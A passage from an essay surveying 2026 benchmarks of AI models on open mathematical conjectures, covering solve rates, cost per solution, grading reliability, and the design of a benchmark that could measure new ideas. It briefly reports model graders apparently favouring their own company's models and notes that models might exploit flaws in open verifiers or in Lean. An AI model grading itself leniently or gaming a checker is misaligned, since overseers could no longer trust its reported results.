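Success rates are far higher on less famous problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which accepts proposed entries from anyone. Google's Gemini selected them from a larger collection, with instructions to avoid famous problems. For example, a model proved a 2025 conjecture about the remainders left when the squares of 1 to n are each divided by n. The conjecture is that the remainders add up to at most (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12.

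With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492, or 30 percent. GPT-5.5 solved 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22 percent. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 43 percent. All of these solutions are formal proofs in Lean.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 200 recent mathematics papers that contained at least one open conjecture and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those that remained, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still left. The later models received the earlier attempts as notes. Together, the three models produced 125 candidate solutions, 70 of them counterexamples and 55 of them proofs.

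A fresh copy of the model that produced each candidate reviewed it, and 84 percent passed. No expert checked the candidates. Those that passed would make up 52 percent of the original 200, but Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their figures as rates of newly solved open problems.

### Three other tests

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 82 open problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven models had up to 12 hours per problem and no internet access, and four models graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra did best. Each grader accepted between 9 and 15 of its solutions, an average of 14 percent of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 7 percent, and the other models scored lower.

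*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) mostly tested rediscovery. Its main experiment used 40 problems that people or AI had solved in 2026, plus ten that were still open. Agents had three hours per problem and had to submit a Lean proof. Without web access, each of the seven models solved between zero and seven of the 40. GPT-6.1 Sol solved the most, and with the live web it solved 27. But agents had fetched a published solution in 167 of the 181 successful attempts with the live web, so that condition mainly tested their ability to find and adapt an existing proof. No model solved any of the open problems on its own.

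*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests models on theorems that have already been proved, not on open problems. It takes 300 theorems from papers at leading conferences in theoretical computer science, removes the proofs, and asks models to write new ones. Models receive the definitions and often the earlier lemmas from the same paper. GPT-5.6 Pro proved 68 percent of the theorems. Google's harness Colosseum reached 71 percent by running on two Gemini models and choosing between their proofs. Claude Opus 5 scored 33 percent, but it ran out of tokens on more than half the tasks before giving an answer.

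| Benchmark | Problems | Limit per attempt | Who grades | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 significant open conjectures | $300 and 72 hours | Lean | 3% |
| OpenProblemBench | 82 open problems | 12 hours | four models | 14% |
| OpenFrontiers | 40 recently solved problems | 3 hours, no web | Lean | 18% |
| OEIS Open | 492 little-known conjectures | $50 | Lean | 30% |
| OEIS Open, random subset | 100 of the 492 | $200 | Lean | 44% |
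| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* | 200 random recent conjectures | up to three passes, usually under $2 each | the solver's own model | 52% after review |
| TCS-Bench | 300 published theorems | varies by model | a model with the published proof | 71% |

### What a solution costs

The cost of a solution should include the cost of failed attempts. Adamczewski reports that Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each OEIS conjecture it solved. If each of the 345 failed attempts used its full $50 budget, the whole run cost about $19,000, or $127 per solution, which is more than ten times the average cost of a successful attempt.

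The same correction can be applied elsewhere:

| Test | Approximate spending | Solved | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run of Astra | $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts by Astra | $220,000 | 5 | $44,000 |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | $19,000 | 147 | $127 |
| *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* | $400 | 105 unverified | $4 |
| OpenAI's October release | $400,000 to $4 million | 372, some only partly | $1,100 to $11,000 |

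The figure for *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* uses the median cost of each pass in place of the average. The last row uses Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, on the assumption that OpenAI spent the same amount on each problem its model failed to solve.

The first row also needs a qualification, because Epoch AI ran Astra before OpenAI had published its prices. Epoch AI calculated Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high, so Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. This excluded Astra's disproof of problem 1, which cost $405 in the same run.

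Returns diminish quickly on the hard problems. The official run found two solutions for about $20,000. The other $200,000 added three, though part of it was spent re-solving the same problems. On the OEIS conjectures, a tenfold increase in spending raised the solve rate by about ten percentage points. If that trend continued, raising the limit from $200 to $2,000 per conjecture would add only about 49 solutions across the full set.

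Still, $10,000 is cheap for a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades, and it is less than a mathematician's salary for a few months. This comparison leaves out the time experts need to understand the proof, and no one has estimated what that time costs.

### Why the rates differ so much

The most important difference is probably how hard people had already tried to solve the problems. OpenProblemBench offers the cleanest comparison because it used the same models and graders for mathematics and physics. One grader, Qwen3.8-Max, accepted Astra's solutions to one of the 46 mathematics problems and eight of the 36 physics problems. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the choice of problems. The mathematics problems are mostly broad, long-standing conjectures, including Goldbach's from 1742, while many of the physics problems require extending a particular construction.

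Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention. The encyclopedia's entries for 47 percent of them list no outside links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of the conjectures. Some fail only for large numbers that a person would not check by hand. A model disproved one of Sun's conjectures with a counterexample at n = 550,172.

Random conjectures from recent papers can be easier still, because their authors may have stated them in passing or carelessly. Jenne and colleagues found candidate counterexamples as simple as a graph with a single point, which the author had almost certainly meant to exclude. The reviewing models classified about 60 percent of the counterexamples from the first two passes as standard examples that any specialist would try. At least nine of the candidate proofs concerned conjectures that a later paper had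 already settled, though three of these included an independent argument.

Requiring proofs in Lean, on the other hand, lowers scores. OpenAI's original proof of the unit distance result took 18 pages, but a later formal version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because one deep theorem was missing from Lean's library and had to be proved from scratch. A model with a $300 budget could find a correct argument of this kind and run out of money before formalising it. FrontierMath Erdős may therefore considerably understate what models can prove in ordinary language. The OEIS conjectures are less affected because most involve only whole numbers and simple operations.

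Grading by models avoids the cost of Lean but introduces mistakes, and these do most damage when successes are rare. Suppose a grader misjudges one proof in ten, in either direction, and a model submits a supposed proof of every problem. If the model really solves 70 percent, the reported score will be

**0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%**

This is close enough. But if the model really solves 3 percent, the reported score will be

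**0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 97% = 12.4%**

and most of the accepted proofs will be wrong. The grader in TCS-Bench agreed with human experts on more than 90 percent of 100 test proofs, which is adequate for scores near 70 percent. A grader of the same quality would be nearly useless on Bloom's list.

Models may also be lenient towards work like their own. In OpenProblemBench, the OpenAI grader accepted 22 solutions from OpenAI's two models but eight from the five models made by other companies. The three other graders accepted 14 to 19 from the OpenAI models and 22 to 26 from the other five. Paparas and colleagues likewise found that a model judges its own proofs poorly but judges another model's quite well. Counting only the eight Astra solutions that all four graders accepted gives a more cautious estimate of its score, about 10 percent, although all four could still make the same mistake.

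Some models also stop early. In OpenFrontiers, the Claude and GPT agents typically ended an attempt within about four minutes, although they had three hours. Yao and colleagues resumed the same sessions and told the agents how much time remained. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol from two solutions to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from none to four. It made little difference for the models with downloadable weights, most of which had already worked longer. A low score can therefore partly reflect how the model was run.

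### What the rates imply for search and for new ideas

Overall, the results fit the view that language models succeed through search and breadth. They solve 30 to 44 percent of conjectures that few people had tried, but about 3 percent of those that specialists had worked on for years. Extra spending brings diminishing returns, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. Astra could solve a few of the Erdős problems repeatedly and many not at all, which resembles the apple-picking model's assumption of limited reach.

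Two results fit this view less well. Access to the 476,000 papers made no difference on the OEIS conjectures, and an archive of earlier web pages and papers did not help consistently in OpenFrontiers. Both should have helped if models mainly needed more methods to try, though the models may already have learned most of the relevant methods in training.

A more elaborate search did not help either. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which evolves a population of partial proofs and has other models rank them, had solved 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 with a simple loop and a few tools, at a similar cost per solution. The comparison isn't entirely fair because Claude was about three months newer than AlphaProof Nexus's main model, but it suggests that improving the model can help more than improving the search procedure.

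There is also some evidence that models can build on partial progress, which Tao had doubted in March. In Jenne and colleagues' third pass, seven of the 11 candidate proofs used work from the first two passes.

A 3 percent solve rate doesn't contradict the view that models already produce new ideas, but it is relevant to whether they do so regularly. In August, a publicly tested model produced new ideas rarely at best on problems like Bloom's.

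The best candidate among the five solutions is the proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. The conjecture is that any network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links, where n is at least k, contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 3, this means that if a network has more than n/2 links, two of them must share a point.

Astra's proof is short. Let m be the number of links. Put the n points in every possible order, and each time count the points linked to the first one. The total is 2m(n − 1)!, because either end of each link can come first, and the remaining points can then follow in (n − 1)! orders. Astra proved by induction on the tree that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, the total can be at most (k − 2)n!. So

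**2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2**

A network with more links than this must contain the tree. Specialists had proved many special cases over six decades but had not found the induction. Counting orderings is a familiar technique, so the delay was probably not due to the lack of a technique.

Adamczewski and Bloom caution that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the five proofs, and that a small change to an existing method can be enough to solve a famous problem. At least some of the proofs do not look like copies of a single hidden source. Astra's four proofs of problem 126 use three different arguments, all fairly short and elementary, and give the bounds n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2).

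## What a decisive benchmark would have to measure

A solve rate counts correct solutions, whether or not they contain a new idea. To settle the dispute over insight, a benchmark would also have to establish how hard people had already tried to solve each problem, how much the answer matters and what was new in the solution. The closest benchmark so far is FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI piloted with 14 problems in January 2026 and expanded to 50 by the end of July.

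### How FrontierMath: Open Problems works

Epoch AI pays mathematicians to contribute unsolved problems from their own research. For the pilot, contributors estimated how many people had seriously attempted each problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-suited mathematician would have to work full time to have an even chance of solving each problem. These guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, though contributors warned that they might be no better than noise.

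An editorial board (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviews the submissions. Each problem belongs to one of four tiers, which Epoch AI defines mostly by who would care about a solution.

| Tier | Standard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | at least ten years old, with attempts by two or more independent teams | a question about hypergraphs, solved by AI |
| Solid Result | a strong researcher in the area would be happy with it as a typical result | a description of a Galois group, solved by AI |
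| Major Advance | a typical number theorist, say, would make time to learn the outline | the M23 polynomial and a question about elections, both solved by people working with AI |
| Breakthrough | a typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it | an algorithm for knots, withdrawn |

AI has therefore had a part in solving problems in each of the three lower tiers.

A program can check answers to an unsolved problem because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. For example, a computer can quickly confirm that a polynomial has the symmetries of M23, but in January no known technique could find such a polynomial. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test in full. For these, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm and tests it on numbers too large for a search to handle.

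Some verifiers provide strong evidence but not proof. The Solid Result problem in the table asks for generators and rules describing the symmetries of equations over the 2-adic numbers, a number system built around divisibility by 2. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* records that Claude Fable 5 produced an answer in June that the verifier accepted. A month later it was still unclear whether a model could prove such an answer correct. David Roe, who had contributed the problem, and David Turturean have since written up the solution.

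Epoch AI retires each problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the published answer. It therefore gives no percentage scores for individual models. It marks a problem that asks for a better record as solved once someone beats the original record, since few people will have tried to beat the new one. This is the right way to apply the proposal to count only improvements on long-studied problems, because it stops a model from getting credit for repeated small improvements on its own record.

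### Caveats and removed problems

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but they made little headway on the real problems and sometimes gave up on recognising that a problem was open. Before any model had solved one, Epoch AI listed five reasons why a future solution might deserve less credit than it seemed to:

- A person may have supplied the conceptual part of a collaboration.
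- An existing result may already do most of the work. Adapting known results in new ways needs no such caveat, since much of mathematics consists of that.
- A company may spend a month of supercomputer time on a search that a model suggested.
- The verifier may accept an answer that falls short of what the contributor had in mind.
- Problems with checkable answers may happen to suit AI.

By mid-September, Epoch AI had removed five problems as flawed. In two cases, including the knot algorithm, it decided that the verifier could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. In another, it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check.

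The other two removals are more awkward because AI had already solved both problems when Epoch AI concluded that they were not important enough. One was the hypergraph question, the first problem on the benchmark that a model solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* congratulated the two people who had obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and reported that three models could solve the problem at least some of the time. Epoch AI may well be right that neither problem is important enough, but removing a problem after a model solves it looks like moving the goalposts, which the list of caveats was meant to prevent. A better rule would keep the original rating on the record and add the correction beside it.

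Epoch AI guesses that 10 to 40 percent of the remaining problems have no solution that a verifier could accept, which would be five to 20 problems out of 50. A model that solved every other problem would then solve 30 to 45 of them, and nobody would know that it had solved all it could.

The question about elections was one of these. Voters approve any number of candidates, and the task was to find an election in which every committee leaves some group of voters with a justified complaint. Becker, Greger and Peters proved that no such election exists, so the verifier could never have accepted an answer. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* reports that they attribute the primary idea and the proof to GPT-6 Astra, after a long interactive session. Peters doubts that the team would have found the proof without Astra, but thinks Astra could not have solved the problem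 from a simple prompt. This is one of the benchmark's most informative results about insight, and it came from reading what the researchers wrote about their proof.

The benchmark also gives an incomplete count of attempts. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. Anyone else can buy access to the verifiers, and as of September OpenAI was the only buyer. Buyers must report successes, but the published conditions don't mention failures. In June Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website. Wang and colleagues released HorizonMath's checking software openly, which lets outsiders inspect it but makes it easier to train a model to exploit any flaws.

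### What a checkable answer cannot show

The benchmark is biased towards constructions and counterexamples because a verifier needs an object to check. Romik points out in the board's commentary, published by Epoch AI, that disproving the Riemann hypothesis would qualify but proving it would not. The most famous AI-assisted result of the year came four months later, and it was a proof of the kind the benchmark excludes. Romik had also predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and mostly counterexamples. He correctly expected a dramatic result but was wrong about its form.

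Checking proofs in Lean would allow a benchmark to include general theorems. Epoch AI decided against using Lean, partly because a model might find a solution but fail to formalise it, and partly because Lean might contain bugs that models could exploit. Bloom hoped someone would build a companion list of formal conjectures, and he later helped build one, FrontierMath Erdős. Together, the two benchmarks cover much more of mathematics than either does alone.

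Neither of them tests the choice of questions, because people pose every problem. They also can't directly test theory-building. A model might invent a theory to solve a problem, but the verifier would give the same answer if the model had used brute force. Litt says that people can judge many of these problems only afterwards, by asking whether the model did something new or scaled up existing ideas or computing power. Bloom wants readers to ask whether a method also solves other problems and whether it changes how mathematicians understand an area. He warns that the answers may take decades.

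A correct answer can come without an explanation, as it did with the Jacobian map. Another problem on the benchmark is to find a 668-row Hadamard matrix. Levent Alpöge announced one in a post on X, along with matrices filling all the other gaps up to 2,000 rows, and described the work as weekend fun. In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) is delighted but reports that some colleagues were annoyed by mathematics in which the post is more or less the result.

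### Training a model only on the past

One way to test whether an AI system can produce new theory is to see whether it can rediscover something whose importance nobody disputes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version in which a system tries to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently.

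General relativity is a demanding test. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, argues that discovering it took a jump to new axioms when there was little data to suggest them. He says models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proof, but lack a mechanism for inventing explanations of this kind. If a properly isolated model derived the theory, that would be strong evidence against both Zahavy's claim and the recombination view.

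It is difficult to isolate a model from later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that asking a current model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it knows, so researchers have to train a new model on old text. One of the largest such models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its developers avoided modern AI tools when converting scanned pages into text, because such tools can insert present-day facts. Talkie's cutoff is too late for a test on general relativity, but it would suit one on Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931.

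*TypewriterLM*, the model described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has a cutoff closer to the one Hassabis wants. Its developers checked for leaks using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model answers correctly about an event after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text. A correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove that the data is clean, because the model may have learned about the event from a modern history book.

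A model can also know too little about the years just before its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese by measuring how well it predicted histories of successive years. The model's knowledge declined gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles that dominate its material on the Qing dynasty end in 1820, and officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. A model trained on text up to 1911 could similarly lack much of the physics of the previous few years, which Einstein needed most.

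Failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might lack insight or might just be too small or have read too few physics papers. The wording of the task also matters, because choosing the question was part of Einstein's achievement, and a prompt to reconcile gravity with special relativity would give the model that question.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues use a cheaper method, restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual terminology and asking current models to reconstruct the solutions. But these models may have read about the discoveries, and could still answer from memory if they recognise a disguised problem. I think a shorter gap between training and discovery is more practical. Researchers could keep a strong model offline and test it on discoveries made after its training ended, as Epoch AI did with the new training method. They could no longer be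 certain that the target is a great theory, but a failure would be much more informative.

### Judging the key step and its later use

For open problems, someone has to read the solution and decide which step made it possible. First Proof shows roughly how much work this takes. In October, its 30 reviewers met for two days to grade five systems on ten problems, with separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. That is 60 reviewer-days for at most 50 solutions. At the same rate, OpenAI's 372 October results would need about 450 reviewer-days. By comparison, running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36, and running the best system cost $1,888.

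The benchmark also needs reviewers who know the relevant techniques well enough to judge what is new in a solution. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat close up) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Sauer knew the trick was old but could see that its use was unexpected. He was stunned, and called the solutions deeply creative. A reviewer who didn't know the trick might have credited the model with inventing it, and one who only checked the references might have dismissed the solutions as borrowed.

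To reduce hindsight bias, specialists could write down which approaches they would try and which they think are hopeless before any model runs. Reviewers could then compare the key step in a model's solution with that list. Gowers's method of measuring the shortest useful set of hints would add a rough scale, especially if the experts who receive the hints have not seen the solution.

Later use is the best test of a new theory, but it is slow. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in OpenAI's October papers if they understood them. If he is right, a valuable idea could go unused for years because the paper is unreadable. Ordinary citation counts would also mislead, because hundreds of papers can cite the Riemann hypothesis as a fact without using anything from its proof. A benchmark should therefore count only papers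 that reuse the proof's method. After consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, OpenAI released its October papers with protocols for revisions and citations, which should make such reuse easier to trace.

### A specification

A benchmark that could move people from all four camps would need seven things.

| Requirement | Objection it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
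| Documented past effort | Search and breadth: the problem was easy but neglected | specialists have to recall failures that nobody published |
| Significance fixed beforehand | Recombination: nobody cared about the result | some ratings will prove wrong and must stay on the record |
| Reliable checking | Any view: the result may be false | verifiers exclude most theorems, and Lean proofs can use up a model's budget |
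| Disclosed budget and attempts | Search and breadth: with enough tries, something will work | developers have to publish their failures |
| A search for prior art | Recombination: the key step was already in print | specialists' time, with no guarantee that they find everything |
| A record of human input | Against the view that models have new ideas: a person supplied this one | full transcripts, some of them confidential |
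| Separate verdicts on result, idea and theory | Human understanding: a correct answer may enlighten nobody | expert reviewers, and years of waiting |

The proposal to count only improved records limits the test to problems people have already worked on, and the results can usually be checked reliably. But it doesn't control the number of attempts, and it's impossible to tell from a record who had the idea behind it or whether there was one.

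Prior art is the hardest item to measure well. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even FrontierMath Erdős does not control for contamination. Disclosure is easier, at least technically, and Epoch AI has published all the code for running that benchmark. By contrast, Leech and colleagues found that the ten October results for which OpenAI published prompts are the only ones with a summary of the model's attempts.

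A record of human input should include the prompt. The prompt for the Galois group problem gives a fact about part of the answer and suggests a theory that may be useful. These mathematical hints are small, but anyone who claims that the model worked without human ideas should mention them.

To answer the objection about understanding, the verdict on ideas should require a mathematician who had no part in the work to explain the key step in writing. If nobody can do this, the verdict should be "undecided", as it would be now for the Riemann proof.

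### Scoring an imagined entry

A record problem already on Epoch AI's list shows how this might work. Epoch AI's *Degree vs. Sensitivity for Boolean Functions* asks for a polynomial that takes n bits and always returns 0 or 1. Starting from all zeros, count how many bits change the answer when flipped alone. This count is the sensitivity s, and the aim is to make it large compared with the degree d. Writing

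**s = d^ω, so ω = log s / log d**

the exponent to beat is log 6/log 3, or about 1.63, which corresponds to degree 3 and sensitivity 6.

Suppose a model returns a degree-5 polynomial in 14 bits, and all 14 bits change the answer. Then ω is log 14/log 5, about 1.64, which would be a new record. The polynomial and all the details in the table are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Past effort | four teams over 25 years, two of which ran large computer searches |
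| Significance | Solid Result, fixed a year before the run |
| Checking | the verifier tried all 16,384 inputs |
| Budget and attempts | 30 problems, 60 runs on each at $200 per run; two problems solved, this one in 3 of 60 runs |
| Prior art | three specialists found the search method in print, but not the symmetry that the model imposed |
| Human input | the published prompt, which contained no hints |
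| New result | yes |
| New idea | probably |
| New theory | undecided, with reviews after two and five years |

The exercise cost $360,000, or $180,000 per solved problem, before paying any reviewers. The record alone would be weak evidence of insight, because the model had 60 runs and people had made only a few serious attempts.

The verdict on the idea depends on whether the symmetry was needed to beat the record. In the imagined logs, the model found that good polynomials for smaller cases stay the same when certain bits change places, and it searched only for polynomials with this symmetry. The reviewers can test this by running the same search without the restriction, using the same amount of compute. If the unrestricted search also beats the record, the symmetry was unnecessary and the verdict changes to "no". If it fails repeatedly, and none of the four teams had listed the symmetry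 as something to try, "probably" is fair. An outside mathematician could raise the verdict to "yes" by explaining why the symmetry helps.

At the two-year review, the reviewers would check whether people or other models had used the symmetry on different problems, and whether it had led to new concepts. Another record for the same quantity would not count towards a new theory.
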